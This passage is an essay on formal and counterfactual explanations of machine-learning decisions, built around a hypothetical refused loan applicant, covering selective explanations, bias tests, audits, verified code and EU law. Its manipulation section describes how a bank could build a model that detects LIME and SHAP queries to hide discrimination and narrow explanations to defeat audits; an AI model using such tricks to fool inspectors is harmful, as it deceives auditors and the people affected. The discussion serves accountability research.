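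Requirements for counterfactual explanations can also conflict. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five fundamentally different types and find four sets of axioms that no program can satisfy in full. All four sets require the program to always return an explanation. A program that never returns one satisfies all the other axioms, so guaranteeing correctness is of little use unless the program must also return an explanation.

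### Choosing among correct explanations

An irreducible explanation of Ana's refusal has to leave out either her job or her district. The bank would probably rather not discuss the district, since addresses often correlate with ethnicity. It can avoid doing so without lying by running the deletion algorithm with the district first in the order, which removes the district and leaves income and job. Ana waits until she has been in her job for a year, applies again, and is refused because of her income and district, even though everything the bank told her was true and free of redundancy.

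A test for bias can miss this too. In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) trained a small neural network to predict which technology workers seek mental health treatment. They count a prediction as biased by gender if all its abductive explanations contain gender, which was true for 393 of 1,257 people. For a yes/no feature, this is equivalent to the prediction changing when only gender is changed, so running the network twice per person would find the same 393. The other 864 predictions count as unbiased, even though gender may appear in some of their explanations. By the same definition, Ana's refusal is not biased by district. That is reasonable for judging whether moving house would have got her this loan, but it hides what will happen when she reapplies.

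The bank could list every explanation. Ana has only two, and she would learn about the district from the second. But some predictions have thousands, and a full list may reveal more about the model to competitors or fraudsters than the bank wants. The list of contrastive explanations is sometimes shorter. Ana would get the loan with a higher income, or with both a longer time in her job and an address outside the district. She would learn about the district from this list too, but only if the bank gave her all of it, since the bank could truthfully tell her just that a higher income would get her the loan.

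A summary by feature is shorter than a list of explanations. For Ana, it would show that income occurs in every explanation, job and district in some, and debts in none. The summary must include the middle group, because listing only the features in every explanation would again omit the district. Finding the features in every explanation is fairly easy. The program varies one feature at a time, holding the others at Ana's values, and checks whether the prediction can change. Finding the features in at least one explanation can be much harder, though Marques-Silva reports algorithms for both tasks that are efficient in practice.

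*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* uses the whole collection of explanations to score each feature, because a single explanation can't fully explain the model's behaviour. One of its three scores, based on an idea from the study of voting power, divides one point equally among the features in each explanation, then averages over all the explanations. Income gets 1/2, and job and district get 1/4 each. These scores show that the district played a part, but they don't show that if Ana's income stays the same, she needs to change both her job and her address.

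Regulators could also settle the choice in advance, for example by requiring banks to try sensitive features last in the deletion algorithm, which makes those features more likely to stay. Ana's explanation would then be income and district. The algorithm could still drop a sensitive feature, however. If a refusal had the explanations "district and income" and "debts", a program that tried removing income first, then debts, then district would return debts alone. But the rule takes no extra work to follow, and it stops the bank from choosing a different order for each applicant.

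### Manipulation and audit

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish two situations in which people ask for explanations. In the first, they want the same thing as the people who provide the explanation, as when engineers debug a model or, to a degree, when doctors use a diagnostic system. In the second, their interests conflict, as when a rejected borrower may sue the bank. The bank has an incentive to make its decision look incontestable, and it controls both the model and the explanation program.

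Bordt and colleagues, writing about LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual program DiCE, argue that a complicated model can be described in so many ways near one point that the bank can pick a convenient description without anyone noticing. They think an outsider can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. In their view, society must then either accept that the owner of a black box has some discretion or forbid the black box and require an interpretable model. Their argument still partly applies to formal methods, because a proof would rule out false explanations but not selective ones. Publishing the model is a more thorough solution, since anyone who could read the loan model's three rules would find both of Ana's explanations in a minute.

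A discriminatory model can also be deliberately built to pass inspection by LIME and SHAP, as Dylan Slack and co-authors showed in 2020. Both programs query the model on artificial inputs, which often combine values in ways that real people's records don't, and the deceptive model contains a detector for such inputs. A bank could refuse every real applicant from certain districts but judge artificial applicants by income alone, and the explanations would then point to income. A solver that has the complete model, including the detector, can't miss the rule for real applicants, because it has to consider every input. This safeguard works only if the bank gives the solver the model it actually uses.

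In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many decisions and explanations an auditor would need to collect to catch a dishonest bank. They treat an explanation as a region around the person the decision is about, together with a simple rule that should match the model in that region. This definition covers Anchors, where the rule is that everyone in the region gets the same class, and roughly covers LIME, but it excludes SHAP, whose scores don't belong to any definite region.

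The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

L(E, f, x) = Pr[ gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ ],

where f is the model, Rₓ is the region around person x and gₓ is the rule for that region. The auditor picks a tolerance γ, such as 5%, and tries to estimate how many people received an explanation with a local loss of γ or more. An average over everyone would not do, since it can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

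An auditor can test an explanation only if the sample includes other people in its region. If one applicant in ten has a low income and a new job, a random sample of 1,000 gives the auditor about 100 people to test that explanation on. If an explanation instead fixes 20 facts, each independently true of half the population, its region contains about one person in a million, and the same sample will almost certainly include nobody else from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data an auditor needs grows as the regions shrink. With many features, the regions in practice are often so small that auditing becomes impossible. A dishonest bank can exploit this by making its explanations narrower. In the extreme case, the region contains only the applicant, and the local loss is zero.

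The theorem covers only auditors who see a random sample of real cases. An auditor who can submit invented applications, as in Ana's test, could put as many as necessary inside one region. These would need to resemble real applications, because the detector of Slack and co-authors is designed to spot invented ones. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't carry out the audit and that an auditor needs deeper access, perhaps to the model's parameters or its training data. They also regard passing the audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust. The explanation "low income and new job" would pass every test of this kind while hiding the district.

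### Errors in the explaining software

Even an honest bank may use a faulty program. Software can check a solver's proof, but the code that builds the query and runs the deletion algorithm can also have bugs. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023), Aurélie Hurault and Marques-Silva proved an explanation algorithm correct using the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a mathematical proof. They then used Coq to generate runnable code from the proof.

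Their algorithm works for *monotonic* classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class. It tests whether a set of features is sufficient by setting all the other features to their lowest values and then to their highest. If the class is the same both times, no combination in between can change it. On the tic-tac-toe board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the pair x3 and x5 passes because (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) both get class 1. Ana's test application relies on the same idea.

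Code that evaluates the model twice per test is far easier to verify than a solver, which is probably why the work began with monotonic models. Marques-Silva described it in 2024 as an initial effort and left other kinds of model to future research. The proof also assumes that the model is monotonic, so if a bank applied the verified code to a model that isn't, the explanations could be wrong even though the code had no bugs.

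Verified code doesn't protect against a bank that runs it on the wrong model. Cryptography can help, even if the model has to stay secret. The bank first publishes a *commitment*, a short string of characters that ties it to one model without revealing that model. For each decision, it then supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the applicant check that a calculation is correct without seeing its confidential parts. Chhavi Yadav and co-authors built such a system for LIME in *ExpProof* (2025). Ana could use it to confirm that the bank had explained the committed model and followed the agreed procedure.

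The proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, not that the procedure gives a good explanation. Even if the bank proves it ran LIME correctly, LIME's top features may not be sufficient for the prediction. For an abductive explanation, the bank would have to prove that no counterexample exists, which may be very hard for a large model. For a monotonic model, it might need little more than the two evaluations and a proof that the model is monotonic. The bank could also commit to a deletion order in advance, so that the proof would show it hadn't picked the order to suit Ana's case.

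### What European law requires

Bordt and colleagues examined the draft of the EU's AI Act in 2022 and found no general duty to explain decisions. Article 86 of the final Act includes one. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the person considers such a decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

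No formal notion fits this closely. "Main elements" might mean the features in one abductive explanation, the features in all of them, or those with the highest scores, and these differ in Ana's case. The system's role depends on how the bank works, for example whether an employee can overrule the model, so no analysis of the model can establish it.

The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its date may not have moved. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and people may find it hard to enforce before the rules on those systems apply.

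The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

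The word "actually" comes close to requiring that an explanation be true of the model, and a substitute model that merely resembles the real one would seem not to meet that requirement. The objection to describing every step also applies to long decision-tree paths, though the Court was concerned with whether people could understand the explanation, not with redundant features.

The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a contrastive explanation, and closer still to the guaranteed counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues, which also give the new values and the facts that have to stay the same. The judgment does not require the explanation to be irreducible or specify which explanation a company should give when there are several. Ana's bank could truthfully tell her that she would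 have got the loan with an income of 30,000. The courts would have to decide whether "the principles actually applied" would oblige it to mention the district as well.

The Court also considered trade secrets. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal one, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. That gives an outside body the kind of access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider necessary, but only after somebody has complained.
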